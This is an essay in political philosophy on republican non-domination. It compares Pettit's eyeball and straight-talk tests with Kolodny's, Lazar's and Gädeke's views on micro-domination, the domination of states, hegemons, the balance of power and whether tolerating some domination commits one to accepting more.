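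Kolodny would replace the concern about power with a concern about rank. In his view, a person can be another's inferior because the other has power over her, because the other has more power than she does over third parties, or because other people give him more regard than he merits. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks such inequalities are bad only when they are "untempered", and less bad the more they are tempered. His threshold therefore marks where inferiority becomes objectionable, and inequalities can be nearer to it or further from it.

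An inequality is tempered if it is brief, if it is confined to certain settings, or if the stronger party can require little. It is also tempered if the weaker party can easily leave, if egalitarian rules regulate it, or if the parties are equals in some deeper way. A football referee has sweeping authority, but it lasts ninety minutes, covers one pitch, and applies to players who may be his equals elsewhere. Caste and bondage have none of these features. Kolodny thinks a citizen's relation to the state also has few of them, because the state affects most of life and nobody can avoid living under one.

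Kolodny therefore adds further conditions for officials. They must have impersonal reasons for holding power and for each use of it. Their decisions must also apply to them. Citizens must have equal opportunity to influence officials and must be able to hold them to account, and officials must not be able to hold citizens to account in the same way. Kolodny leaves open whether all of these conditions are necessary, including the democratic one about influence.

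Pettit objects that officials might meet these conditions just by choosing to. If nothing forces them to act on impersonal reasons, citizens are relying on their good will, as slaves rely on a kindly master's. He sees the same weakness in Kolodny's account of private life, on which inequality of power makes someone an inferior only if the stronger party uses or endorses the power, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit concludes that either party could end the subordination by a change of attitude, and that the weak would have themselves to blame if they failed to be defiant. Nora, the wife in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, would have no complaint about being made an inferior as long as her husband Torvald was entirely well disposed towards her, even though the law put her in his power.

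Part of this reply is too quick, because by Pettit's own summary any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, and feeling grateful for a power's non-use counts as submission. Torvald's good will would therefore not end Nora's subordination if she were grateful for it, and her defiance would not end it if he still enjoyed his position. But if he regretted his power and never used it, and she felt neither fear nor gratitude, Kolodny would have to say that she was not subordinate to him, while Pettit would say that the law still left her in his power. The eyeball test seems to give the better result in this case, since she would have good reason for fear whether or not she felt any.

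Republicans could still use Kolodny's list. Most of his tempering factors also make power less dominating, because they limit its range or make it easier to escape. If the law guarantees those limits, so that they don't depend on the stronger party's goodwill, they help explain why many people who are under someone's authority for part of the day can still look that person in the eye.

### Many small powers

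All of these thresholds can fail wherever they are set. O'Shea introduced the term *micro-domination* in an article on disability, for decisions that are each too minor to contest but that together weigh heavily on someone's life. One of his examples is a patient in a psychiatric hospital where the staff decide when she may use the telephone, whom she may spend time with, and other matters she describes as mundane and routine. Together these decisions, each a nuisance at most, are stifling and leave her far from equal to her nurses.

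Lazar turns this into an objection to thresholds in general. Suppose a government decides to concentrate on power that can cause lasting physical injury. It would clearly target a judge who can sentence people to death on a whim. It would ignore a factory manager who decides each week which worker gets the most repetitive job on the production line, because a week of that job injures nobody. But if he gives one worker the job every week for her whole career, it will probably damage her body permanently, and an inspector who looked at any single week would miss this.

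The eyeball test can fail in the same way. Lazar imagines a committee of Pettit's admirers who audit a psychiatric ward. They list the nurses' powers and ask of each whether a patient could still look a nurse in the eye if the nurse had only that power. She probably could if the nurse only decided when she has dinner, or only when she goes to bed. The power to decide when she may use the toilet is a harder case, but Lazar thinks it would still pass. The committee therefore approves every power on the list, and the patient remains as much under the nurses' control as before.

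This is a mistake in applying the test, and Lazar doesn't claim otherwise. Pettit could agree that the patient fails it. But it is an easy mistake to make, because people usually examine powers one at a time. Parliaments debate whether to give the police a new power without reviewing everything the police can already do. Unions and companies fight over particular powers of employers. If each new power is small enough to pass by itself, a long series of reasonable decisions can produce a relationship that nobody would have approved as a whole.

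The thresholds for serious cases and for trivial ones are both vulnerable. Someone who applies Laborde's or Shapiro's criterion to one power at a time may put off dealing with a relationship that, as a whole, threatens a worker's health. Excluding trivial powers from the definition of domination, as O'Shea's distinction between needs and wants would, is a worse error, because the relationship then won't even be counted as something to deal with later. McCammon's criterion is safer, as Lazar acknowledges, because it already depends on how wide a range of demands the stronger party could make.

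Complaint procedures have a related weakness, which is that nothing happens until a victim decides that something is worth reporting. Suppose a landlord gives his tenant three petty orders a week about the garden, the bins and the curtains. Putting up with each order costs her the equivalent of £5, while taking one to a tribunal would cost her the equivalent of £60 in fees, time and ill feeling. She will never complain, although the orders cost her £780 a year. Challenging the landlord's whole practice in one £60 hearing would be worthwhile, but tribunals usually hear complaints about particular decisions.

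The tribunal might take her silence as a sign that all is well. The figures are invented, but Lazar cites a 2017 UK Supreme Court finding that higher fees for employment claims had particularly deterred people with claims of low monetary value. The risk of retaliation also deters people, as tenants who ask for repairs often discover.

Resigning is no better a remedy. Some republicans hope that workers can restrain employers by threatening to resign, especially if a basic income would support them. Alex Gourevitch calls that threat a "nuclear option", which nobody would believe in a minor disagreement. A worker whose grievance is the number of small intrusions may never find one that seems worth resigning over.

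Governments can make it easier to complain by cutting fees, accepting anonymous reports and making people less dependent on those they complain about. They can also send inspectors without waiting for a complaint. This costs more, and the inspectors will spend much of their time on people who have done nothing wrong, but they will visit places where everyone has stopped complaining.

### Judging whole relationships over time

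The obvious remedy is to assess powers together. The committee on the ward should have asked whether a patient could look a nurse in the eye given *everything* the nurse may decide. This would fix the problem with the checklist, and Pettit's test allows it. His test is about a person's status, so it ought to cover all her relationships together. It may need to, since a patient's doctor, landlord and benefits officer might each have modest power over her, and a review of any one relationship would miss their combined power.

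Lazar says that in practice nobody can stay at that level for long. Pettit proposes general measures such as universal education, medical insurance and criminal law, which protect people regardless of who threatens them. But he also wants special protection for wives, employees and debtors, and designing it requires examining what husbands, employers and creditors can do. Republicans who write about policy end up discussing topics such as prosecutors' discretion or the conditions attached to welfare payments, and are again tempted to go through the powers one by one.

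Time is the harder problem, because how much a relationship harms someone can depend on how long it lasts, and usually nobody knows that in advance. People become servile through years under another person's will, but after the first month a worker who will leave in the spring looks just like one who will stay for thirty years. Lazar mentions the American argument that fast-food jobs needn't be good because the workers are students or teenagers on their way to something better. If that were true, bad treatment at work might do little damage to their standing. But many of them never leave, and insecure work such as zero-hour contracts makes it even harder to guess who will.

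Republicans have a partial answer that Lazar doesn't consider. They judge power by what its holder *could* do, and a manager who may assign the repetitive job every week without limit already has the power to injure a worker who has nowhere else to go, even though the injury would take years. On this view, an inspector only has to ask what the rules would let the manager do if the worker stayed, without predicting how long she will stay or how he will treat her.

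This is more cautious than guessing, but it could count too much as domination. Many managers could make an employee miserable over thirty years if they used every small power against her, yet most of those employees can probably look their managers in the eye. It is often easier to prevent the harm than to identify who is at risk. A rule that nobody may do the repetitive job for more than two weeks in a row would remove the manager's power to injure anyone with it, and the factory would not have to predict whose career will be long. Limits on the total use of a power are a natural response to micro-domination because they leave each single decision alone.

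Lazar puts more hope in democracy. Workers who share in running a firm can refuse to create a post with a stifling collection of petty powers, and they can vote out a manager without picking one decision to complain about. He admits that they may still keep quiet about minor issues in a meeting to save good will for more important ones. Patients on a psychiatric ward would find self-government harder than factory workers would, since some are there against their will and many won't stay long enough to change anything. Unannounced visits by inspectors who look at everything the nurses are allowed to decide would probably help them more.

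## How domination and its thresholds apply to states

A weak state can seldom turn to an authority that could overrule whoever dominates it, whereas a patient on a psychiatric ward can at least hope for an inspector who can overrule her nurses. It is also less obvious why dominating a state would be wrong, since a state feels no fear and has no life of its own to lead. Republicans therefore have to explain whom the domination of a state harms before they can say how much protection against it is enough.

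### What it means to dominate a people

In his 2016 paper, Pettit uses "people" for the individuals whom a state rules within its territory and claims to speak for. They need not share a language, religion or ancestry, and living under the same state may be all that unites them. An outside agent dominates a people if it has uncontrolled power to interfere in the decisions of the state that speaks for them.

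Pettit did not originally allow that states could be dominated. In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke quotes his statement in *Republicanism* that a dominated agent always has to be "an individual person or persons". He has since applied the idea to states, though in his 2026 paper he still assumes that a collective's domination matters, if at all, only through its effect on individuals. He was blunter in his 2016 paper, where he says "for the record" that he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such.

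Individuals are harmed because they lose control over their own state. Suppose the citizens of a small country elect a government that has promised free hospitals, but the country's main creditor can stop the plan by calling in its loans. The voters control their government, but the creditor's power over the government is also power over them, and they have no say in how it is used. Even if the creditor likes the plan, they will get free hospitals only with its permission.

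Pettit contrasts such constraints with those a state accepts by treaty, which leave its citizens in control. The contrast is sound in principle, but a desperate government may sign almost anything, so a signature is good evidence of control only if the state could have refused without serious harm.

Gädeke thinks that dominating a group also harms its members as participants in choices that only a group can make. An orchestra can decide to perform Mahler's Fifth Symphony, but a single violinist cannot, and only a state can decide to introduce free health care. Whoever dominates the group dominates its members in this role, however secure they are in their private lives. The group loses options and cannot plan reliably. It may also change its plans to suit the powerful, as when a government drops its hospital scheme because lenders might dislike it. Its members also lose standing, because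 other groups need not take their joint decisions seriously.

Kolodny's rival theory is less useful to a weak state. As Pettit reports in the 2026 paper, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be each other's inferiors, and that ranking an individual below a collective body is close to a category mistake. A small country that defers to a large one would then not be subordinate in his sense, although some of its people might still be subordinate to some of the large country's people.

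### Which states have a claim against domination

Pettit calls his international theory a republican law of peoples, after *The Law of Peoples* (1999) by the liberal philosopher John Rawls. Gädeke points out that both men divide states into those with full standing in the international community and those without it. For Pettit, a state has full standing if it is *representative*, meaning that its people control it through elections, contestation and other ways of holding it to account. Oppressive states fail this condition, and he usually groups them with ineffective states, which cannot provide even basic services.

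In Pettit's theory, every people has a claim against outside domination, but a state has one only if it is representative. He says it "would be madness" to make the external freedom of an oppressive or ineffective state an ideal, since that could amount to licensing mass murder inside its borders. A tyrant could then invoke his country's freedom against anyone who tried to stop him.

It is hard to decide which states are representative enough. If a state had to leave its citizens entirely undominated to qualify, Pettit's international order might have no members. James Bohman (2014), reviewing *Just Freedom*, says that the non-dominating states the book describes do not yet exist. He adds that the United States fails many of its poor citizens, and that the European Union has let many people in member states such as Greece go without adequate health care.

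Pettit sets a somewhat lower threshold. According to Gädeke, he allows in *Just Freedom* that an undemocratic state may count as representative if it functions and does not oppress anyone. Such a state represents its citizens *indicatively*, roughly as a jury represents a town by resembling it, even though the citizens cannot make it respond to them. This admits more states to the international order but weakens the reason for protecting them. The creditor in the hospital example harms citizens by taking away their control over their state, so if they had no control to begin with, the harm needs another explanation.

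### What peoples should be free to do

In Pettit's view, just as a free person is secure in the basic liberties, a free people is secure in its *sovereign liberties*, the choices that every people can make without taking the same choices away from others. They exclude military, economic and diplomatic interference with other peoples, except perhaps in retaliation for earlier offences. They also exclude emptying shared fishing grounds, worsening climate change and oppressing one's own population.

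The Westphalian treaties of the seventeenth century let princes do more or less as they wished at home. Pettit thinks peoples today can expect much less. He does not list the sovereign liberties, and says that agreement on them may emerge only after long debate and compromise.

The missing list matters because it would determine which kinds of pressure wrong a people. Pettit's example of economic interference is a sanction that replaces the option of annexing a territory with the option of annexing it and incurring a penalty. The sanction interferes with the would-be conqueror, but annexation is not a sovereign liberty, so the conqueror can hardly complain of lost freedom. If the same sanction punished a country for raising its minimum wage, the country would probably have a complaint. Subsidies to a steel industry are harder to classify because they may help one country's workers at the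 expense of another's.

Agents other than states can also dominate a people. A transnational church can threaten its members in a country with excommunication, and an armed network can threaten terror. A multinational corporation can tell a government that it will move its factories abroad unless taxes fall. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other bodies that states set up by treaty can withhold help or recognition.

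### Pettit's remedies

Pettit wants states to agree on the sovereign liberties and to back them with an effective system of international law. He also wants them to control criminal networks and multinational corporations, and to cooperate on matters such as public health and trade. Other tasks arise only because the world is so imperfect. States should help peoples whose governments cannot prevent famine, protect people from oppressive governments if the collateral harm is acceptable, and provide for refugees.

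Weak states should also work together. Countries with rich mineral deposits often compete to attract the same mining companies, and Pettit suggests that they could resist environmental damage better by cooperating. He does not think they should rely entirely on international bodies, because strong states may have undue influence there.

It is less clear why a strong state would cooperate. Pettit observes that most states at least claim to want a world of equally free peoples. A state that openly ignored this ideal would lose other states' esteem, and with it some of its *soft power*, its ability to influence them without force or payment. That loss is real, but probably small for a state whose markets or protection the others cannot do without.

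Pettit also restricts how states may carry out these tasks. They should act on standards that all of them recognize. They should give aid jointly, since a single benefactor could make a people dependent on its goodwill. And they should intervene in a country only in the name of already established standards, such as widely accepted human rights, and not to promote a contested ideal.

In a footnote, Pettit adds that citizens and outsiders may need different thresholds. A government might allow its citizens so little freedom that revolution is permissible, yet not treat them badly enough to permit foreign intervention. This is plausible, because outsiders who remove a bad government acquire power over the people they have freed. If the thresholds differ, outsiders can leave such a government alone without judging that its citizens are free.

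### The straight-talk test

In *Just Freedom*, as Princeton Alumni Weekly describes it, Pettit proposes the eyeball test for freedom among people, the tough-luck test for freedom between people and their governments, and the *straight-talk test* for freedom among nations.

A people passes Pettit's test for peoples to the extent that its representatives can talk straight with the representatives of other peoples. Pettit wrote in 2016 that nothing should prevent "straight talking and square dealing" between them, or at least nothing that could be remedied in the long run. Diplomats may still bargain strategically, but none should have to plead like a supplicant or be entitled to talk like a master. Pettit admits that this test is less vivid and persuasive than the eyeball test.

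The straight-talk test, as Pettit words it in 2016, has somewhat different requirements from an eyeball test applied to states. A review in Australian Book Review makes the two sound alike by describing the test in *Just Freedom* as whether states can look at each other without fear or deference.

The straight-talk test is stricter than the eyeball test in some ways. The eyeball test concerns whether the weaker party has good reason for fear or deference, whereas under the straight-talk test the stronger party also has no right to a master's tone. Pettit adds that the ability to talk straight should be a matter of common recognition. A person who is safe without knowing it can still pass the eyeball test, but a small state whose safety nobody had noticed would presumably still plead with its neighbours and so fail the straight-talk test.

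The straight talk test may be too easy to pass in other ways, because a delegate can speak frankly without being free to act on what she says. She might denounce a trade agreement in the morning and sign it in the afternoon because refusing would do her country too much harm. The phrase "square dealing" presumably rules this case out, but we can apply it only if we know what would have happened to her country if she had refused, and we can't learn that from how she spoke.

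The most important difference is that the straight-talk test, unlike the eyeball test, makes an exception for obstacles that nobody can remedy. A woman with good reason to fear her husband fails the eyeball test even if no reform could help her. But a small country next to a much larger one might pass the straight-talk test if the difference in size is permanent and no feasible institution could offset it. Pettit probably means only that a standard for states should not require the impossible, but whether a country passes then depends on forecasts about which institutions are feasible. Two people could agree exactly about how exposed a country is and still disagree about whether its people is free, because one of them has more faith in international courts.

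The words "to the extent that" also make the straight-talk test more a matter of degree than of pass or fail. A country might be able to talk straight with most of its neighbours but not with its main supplier of gas, or about fishing but not about foreign bases. Pettit says that no abstract measure can settle how much protection is enough. Within one society, the strictest local standards help to settle it. States share fewer standards, and Pettit hopes that they will develop more.

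### Peoples whose states do not represent them

Gädeke argues that unrepresentative states also have a claim against domination, because dominating a dictatorship harms the dictator's subjects as well as the dictator. This responds to the worry that, if outside domination harms people by weakening their control over their state, dominating a dictatorship harms only the dictator.

Her first argument uses Pettit's own theory of groups. He and Christian List hold that a group is an agent in its own right if it can keep its judgments consistent, for instance by taking a trial vote and revising whatever conflicts with earlier decisions. But Pettit allows that some such groups have largely passive members, whom the leaders need only pacify. As long as the members could protest, they have a little control. If so, the subjects of many undemocratic states belong to a group agent, and anyone who dominates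 the group dominates them as members.

One could object that club members have some control because they can resign, whereas people generally cannot resign from a state. Gädeke is prepared to grant this, but she replies that even people with no control over their state keep what she calls *constitutive power*, the ability to take over its institutions and begin to govern themselves. Pettit himself describes such a population as a potential collective agent.

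In her example, a brutal dictator rules a small country, A, and a much stronger neighbour, B, dominates A. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free state. They cannot change the balance of power between the two countries, so they can reform A only in ways that B likes or is indifferent to. B's power still limits what the people of A can make of their state, as it did before the revolution. Gädeke makes a similar point about lenders that can demand the restructuring of a country's institutions in return for urgent loans. The citizens may protest, but the lenders are not part of the institutions that the citizens could take over.

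This explains well why Pettit extends the claim against domination to every people. But it does not show that dominating a dictatorship always leaves its subjects worse off, because the dictator also restricts their constitutive power. If B's pressure forced him to legalize opposition parties, the people of A might be better able to take over their state, though still within limits set by B. A republican who accepts that domination comes in degrees therefore has to compare the people's position with and without B.

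Pettit has used this kind of comparison to justify outside control. In a 2010 article that Gädeke quotes, he says that we may "applaud certain exercises of dominating control" over illegitimate states. Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni make a similar argument for exceptional cases. Gädeke replies that the comparison is harder to make than it looks. A politically oppressive state may still protect its citizens' economic interests by enforcing contracts and keeping the currency stable. Outside pressure can also entrench local oppressors. Critics of democracy promotion say that elections imposed from outside have often strengthened elites already in power.

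If a powerful state decides for itself when its control over another country does more good than harm, it is already dominating that country, and its own judgment cannot justify that power. Gädeke adds that a state can interfere for a single purpose and then stop, whereas domination is a continuing relationship. For example, a government that sends troops into another country to prevent a massacre may still be able to dictate that country's budget ten years later.

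Gädeke therefore wants an international order that recognizes every state as a member. The members' shared institutions could still authorize and control interference against tyrants. Pettit's 2016 restrictions come close to this. If states intervened only together and on recognized standards, their power over the target would no longer be unchecked, and it would be odd to call it dominating. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an oppressive government should have a seat in those institutions. Gädeke's view has the advantage of giving an oppressed people a voice there before they win control of their state, although until then their oppressor would speak for them.

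### Domination without an identifiable dominator

All the dominators on Pettit's list are agents with a will of their own. His law of peoples is therefore open to the objection that it overlooks *structural* domination, which arises from how the world is arranged rather than from what an identifiable agent imposes, deliberately or through neglect. On this objection, Pettit also exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a well-run state can free its citizens by itself.

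Pettit worries about corporations that exploit governments' desire for investment. But suppose no company has made a threat, and a finance minister cuts the tax on profits because she expects thousands of investors to move their money if she doesn't. The investors have never met and could not act together, so they are not a capable team by Lovett and Pettit's standard. No single investor could hurt the country much. On Pettit's account, it seems that nobody dominates her government, even though it is no more able to raise the tax than if one large company had forbidden it.

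In a footnote to his 2016 paper, Pettit says that people suffer structural domination when they live under structures that make it easier for other agents to dominate them. Relieving domination by agents will often mean changing those structures first. This definition covers many real cases, such as trade rules that leave a country with a single buyer for its crops, but not the case of the finance minister, because her difficulty doesn't put her in anyone's power.

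Pettit could say that investors limit a country's options much as a mountain limits a village's, reducing the extent of its freedom without dominating it. The reply is consistent, but unlike a mountain, investors respond to laws that governments wrote and could rewrite together. A republican can treat the tax problem as serious without calling it domination, but anyone who measures only domination will overestimate how much some governments can decide.

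Structures and agents can also dominate people in combination. Gädeke cites Rainer Forst's account of "multiple domination", in which governments, elites or warlords dominate people locally while global actors cooperate with those rulers and partly dominate them as well. A farmer in such a country might gain nothing if her government became freer of foreign creditors, and little from a new government that the creditors still controlled.

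### Benevolent hegemons

A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to lead or organize many others, and it can do so without much open force. In *Beyond Consent and Coercion* (2013), Alexander Lanoszka proposes distinguishing hegemons by republican criteria instead of by their benevolence. The two methods can rank the same two hegemons in opposite orders.

Suppose one hegemon keeps its markets open to its allies, defends them at its own expense and has never punished any of them, but could reverse all of this tomorrow. A second hegemon drives hard bargains and complains that its allies are lazy. But its allies can take it to a court whose rulings it could not ignore without serious harm to itself, they can end the leases on its military bases, and several of them could find another protector. Most people would call the first hegemon more benevolent, but by republican criteria it also dominates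 its allies more, because only its good will protects them.

The allies' consent also does not settle whether the hegemon dominates them. Weak states may praise a hegemon sincerely, or for the same reasons a slave flatters his master. Their consent restrains the hegemon only if they could withdraw it without ruining themselves and the hegemon would then lose something it values. Pettit's rule against single benefactors follows the same reasoning, since a people that depends on one state's generosity has to stay in its favour.

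A hegemon may also restrain itself by founding institutions. If it can leave them without losing anything, they protect other states about as well as a legal code protects subjects whose rulers can repeal it overnight. But the institutions reduce its power, even though it designed them, if it would lose bases, trade and allies by leaving. So it matters little whether the hegemon joined out of generosity or self-interest.

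### Gunslingers and the balance of power

Some states rely on a rival of equal strength for protection instead of on a court or a protector. Whether this frees them from domination depends on whether domination can be mutual. Schmidt says that two evenly matched gunslingers, each of whom can kill the other, dominate each other. But Gädeke, following what she calls Pettit's classic conception, defines domination as an asymmetric relation, in which the more powerful agent can interfere arbitrarily with the other's choices. By that definition neither gunslinger dominates the other, although both are in great danger.

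If Schmidt is right, two equal powers that could destroy each other are both unfree, and an arms race that kept them level could make both less free. They could become free only by reducing what each can do to the other, through disarmament or a common authority. If domination must instead be asymmetric, a balance of power leaves both undominated. Domination would begin when one fell behind, even if the other had built no new weapons.

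Neither view seems right for every balance, because equally strong parties can be restrained to very different degrees. Suppose a state would gain 10 from attacking its rival and lose 40 if the rival struck back. If the rival would probably still be able to strike back, so that the chance of retaliation is 90 per cent, the attacker's expected loss is 36, which is more than it would gain. If a surprise attack would probably destroy the rival's weapons, leaving only a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 4, which is less than the gain. The two states may have equal arsenals in both cases. The gunslingers are in the second position, since whoever draws first may never face return fire.

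Pettit's earlier remarks to McMahon about retaliation suggest this middle view. A state's ability to retaliate reduces a rival's power to interfere at will, but only to the extent that this ability would survive an attack and the rival believes the state would use it. It also protects only a limited range of choices. Nuclear weapons can protect a country strongly against invasion but do little to protect its choices about tariffs or fishing, because its rival knows it would probably not use them in such disputes.

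Such rivals may both pass the straight-talk test, since neither has to plead and neither can talk like a master. This is an odd result, because both have excellent reason for fear and so would fail an eyeball test for states.

A balance between great powers also does little for other states. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a part of Poland, partly to keep the balance between them, and by 1795 they had divided the rest. Small states can sometimes play one great power against another, which gives them alternatives, like an employee with several job offers, but they lose this advantage as soon as the great powers agree.

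### What republicans say about the present order

None of these writers considers today's inequalities of power between states acceptable on the whole. In Pettit's image of a just world, every human being belongs to a free people and no free people is dominated from outside. He calls these two ideals relatively utopian, and he thinks states are locked into the present system. He therefore mainly holds that present inequalities are unjust but hard to remove.

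He also suggests that, for now, we may have to aim for "a certain threshold of approximation" to his ideal. He is discussing people's control over their own states, but he gives no reason to expect faster progress in relations between states. This threshold would be lower than the threshold for freedom. A people that reached it would have as much protection as we can realistically aim for now, but could still complain that this is not enough.

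Pettit accepts some inequalities. His ideal does not require countries to have equal wealth, populations or armies, as long as each people is secure in its sovereign liberties. He also mentions without complaint that the United Nations Security Council has only five permanent members, which he describes as a concession to history and power. Those five can veto the Council's resolutions, including ones directed at themselves, so the arrangement seems hard to reconcile with his requirement that no state be a master. He may think the Council could not exist without it.

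Gädeke is less accommodating, treating lenders' power to restructure a country's institutions as a wrong to its people, whoever governs them. She also rejects strict non-interference as biased towards the status quo. Wood holds that freedom requires either equal power or a global sovereign, which also implies that the present order leaves people dominated. Lanoszka offers a way to compare hegemons, but it does not by itself determine how much hegemony is acceptable.

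Laborde comes closest to saying that some of these inequalities don't warrant concern. Her threshold gives priority to power that could deprive people of basic capabilities, so a rich country's ability to bully another rich country over tariffs would have lower priority. But she also holds that domination is always an evil, so the weaker country's complaint is valid even if others come first.

The exception in the straight-talk test makes Pettit's own view harder to state exactly. A weaker people would have no republican complaint about an inequality between states that could never be remedied, because it would not count against their freedom. But they have a valid complaint today if the inequality could be remedied, even if that would take a century of building institutions. Pettit seems to expect that most inequalities can be remedied, since he names the states, agencies and campaigning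 organizations that could start work on them.

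## Whether accepting some domination commits a theorist to accepting more

A government can live beside a stronger neighbour for decades without doing anything about the neighbour's power. If the neighbour then becomes much stronger, someone may argue that the government has already accepted domination and cannot object on principle to more of it. Whether that follows depends on why the government put up with the original power. It may have thought the power harmless, or it may have hated it and seen no way to escape it. People would say that the government "tolerated" its neighbour in either case.

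### Four ways to tolerate a power

Suppose a country draws a tenth of its water from a river that its upstream neighbour has dammed and can shut off whenever it likes. The country's government has never tried to change this. The neighbour now plans dams on several other rivers that would give it control of nine-tenths of the country's water.

The government may have *judged the old dam harmless*. If it could replace a tenth of its water from wells within a week, the neighbour had little to threaten it with. That reason depended on the amount being small, so it doesn't apply to nine-tenths of the water.

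It may have *judged the neighbour's power justified*. Perhaps floods endanger both countries, and the engineers upstream must be able to close the gates without asking anyone. This reason justifies only as much power as flood control needs, so it would not justify new dams on rivers that never flood. Lazar mentions a historical case in which a justification stopped applying. Thomas Paine and Abraham Lincoln accepted apprenticeship and wage labour as a stage of life, in which a worker served someone else while saving for land or a workshop of his own. That picture of the economy soon became outdated after the Industrial Revolution. A worker who would never have his own workshop might take the same orders as an apprentice, but the old reason for accepting his position did not apply to him.

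The government may have *excused* the old dam because only a war could have taken it from the neighbour. Pettit takes roughly this attitude to the present inequalities between states. But this excuse covers only what nobody can remove, and preventing a new dam may be far easier than removing an old one. If the new dams would also be impossible to remove once built, the government has even more reason to object now.

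Excusing domination can also turn into approving of it. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, recounts Pettit's explanation of why Jeremy Bentham defined liberty as non-interference. Bentham wanted a freedom that everyone could realistically have equally, and servants could enjoy non-interference while still having masters. He fitted the ideal to what seemed achievable, and McBride treats this as a warning about letting realism shape the content of a theory. A government that moves from "we cannot remove this dam" to "there is nothing wrong with this dam" makes a similar mistake, and will find it harder to object to the next dam.

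Finally, the government may have put up with the dam as *the lesser evil*, because its only escape was to seek the protection of a third state that would have dominated it more. This reason extends most easily to greater domination, since even losing control of nine-tenths of its water might be better than being occupied. But the government has to compare the options it has each time. Choosing the lesser evil also doesn't make it good, so the government can still complain about it.

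The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* uses the word more strictly. One can tolerate only what one objects to, so a government that sees no harm in the dam is indifferent to it. Toleration must also be voluntary, so a government that can do nothing about the dam is only enduring it. A powerless party can still be tolerant if it would leave the thing alone even with the power to stop it. We could ask whether the downstream government would take control of the dam if it could do so without risk or loss. If it would, we can infer very little about its principles from its years of silence.

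On this account, people tolerate something they object to when their reasons for accepting it outweigh their objection, and they stop when the reasons for rejecting it become stronger. They therefore distinguish what they approve of, what they object to but tolerate, and what they refuse to tolerate. Toleration always has a limit, so it isn't odd to tolerate some domination and reject more. But the idea of toleration doesn't determine where that limit lies.

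Sometimes the reason for tolerating a small inequality of power is also a reason to oppose a large one. The encyclopedia entry describes groups of roughly equal power that tolerate each other because fighting would do both too much harm, and gives the Peace of Augsburg of 1555 as an example. If one group becomes much stronger, it may no longer see a reason for restraint. A state that accepts a somewhat stronger neighbour because each can still hurt the other has good reason to oppose a change that would end that mutual threat.

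### Thirty small steps

Another argument relies on how gradually power can grow. Suppose we could measure a state's domination on a scale from 0 to 100, and its government accepts the current level of 30. A rise of 2 seems too small to make an acceptable position unacceptable, so the government should also accept 32, and then 34. After thirty such rises it would have accepted 90, close to complete subjection.

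This is a version of the sorites paradox, named after *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* says that Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher, usually gets the credit for it. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

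The argument works just as well backwards. If domination of 90 is unacceptable, and a fall of 2 is too small to make an unacceptable position acceptable, then 88 is also unacceptable. Thirty such steps lead down to 30, and another fifteen lead to 0, so a state that nobody dominates would be in an unacceptable position. Since the same reasoning supports both conclusions, it gives no good reason to accept either.

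Most philosophers who study vagueness think that the sorites argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about what it is. *Epistemicists* hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries, but that nobody can discover where they are. On their view, some step of 2, perhaps the one from 56 to 58, takes the state from acceptable to unacceptable domination. *Supervaluationists* hold that a vague word leaves its boundary partly undecided, so there are many permissible places to draw it. Suppose the line may be drawn anywhere from 50 to 70. Wherever it is drawn, 30 is acceptable and 90 is not, so both of those claims are true. It is also true that some step crosses the line, although which step does so depends on where the line is drawn.

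On either view, a blurred boundary can separate clear cases. Of the thirty steps, the first ten are clearly acceptable, the next ten are borderline, and the last ten are clearly unacceptable. A critic who accepts 30 and rejects 90 therefore doesn't have to say where the line is. One who accepts 54 and rejects 58 has a harder task, because reasonable people could put both on the same side.

Some increases in power also matter much more than others of the same size. Suppose a company makes its decisions by a simple majority of shares, and one investor raises her holding from 30 per cent to 90 per cent, two points at a time. The step from 50 to 52 per cent lets her pass any motion over everyone else's opposition, which none of the earlier steps did. A sorites argument depends on each step making only a slight difference, so it fails at this one. Similarly, a small rise in a state's strength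 might leave its neighbours unable to retaliate.

Gradual change is still dangerous in practice, even if the argument is bad. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on the dieter who doesn't care about the weight that one chocolate will add. The dieter is right about each chocolate but ends up heavier than he wanted. A government that asks every year whether a slight loss of independence is worth a quarrel may likewise always answer no, and each loss may leave it less able to resist the next. It would do better to set a limit in advance, say 60, and enforce it even against a rise of 2. Choosing 60 over 58 would be arbitrary, as is setting the age of majority at eighteen, but having a limit somewhere in the borderline range would not be.

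### Trading one kind of domination for another

A hegemon might add some domination of its own but end more of it elsewhere. Suppose it gains enough power over 20 states to raise the domination of each by 2, which adds 40 in total, and that it ends rivalries among them that accounted for 50. The total falls by 10. Someone who wants to minimize the sum of domination, as Lovett does, should prefer the hegemon to the rivalries. (Lovett counts the domination of individuals, so he would also have to allow for the size of each population.)

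A threshold theorist has to ask how the domination is distributed. If a people is adequately protected only while its domination is 60 or less, it remains so after a rise from 20 to 22, but not after a rise from 59 to 61. She would refuse the hegemon if even one state fell below adequate protection, although total domination had fallen.

Her refusal is harder to defend if the rivalries had already left other states without adequate protection. Suppose the rivalries mainly affected two small states.

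| | Domination of each before | Domination of each after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states caught in the rivalries | 80 | 57 |
| 1 state near the line | 59 | 61 |
| 17 other states | 20 | 22 |
| Total for all 20 | 559 | 549 |

Two peoples gain adequate protection and one loses it. A theorist whose *goal* is for as many peoples as possible to have adequate protection would accept the hegemon, as the minimizer does, but one who treats adequate protection as a *constraint*, which nobody may breach even to protect others, would refuse. A threshold alone therefore doesn't rule out trade-offs, and a theorist who wants to rule them out must also hold that nobody may push one people below it for the sake of others.

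Not all republicans have settled this question. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, distinguish theorists who make non-domination absolute from those who treat it as one principle among several, with some priority over the rest. They put Pettit's *Republicanism* in the first group and Lovett's 2010 book in the second. But their distinction is about how non-domination compares with other values, so a theorist who would never give up any people's freedom for the sake of prosperity might still give up one people's freedom for the sake of two others'.

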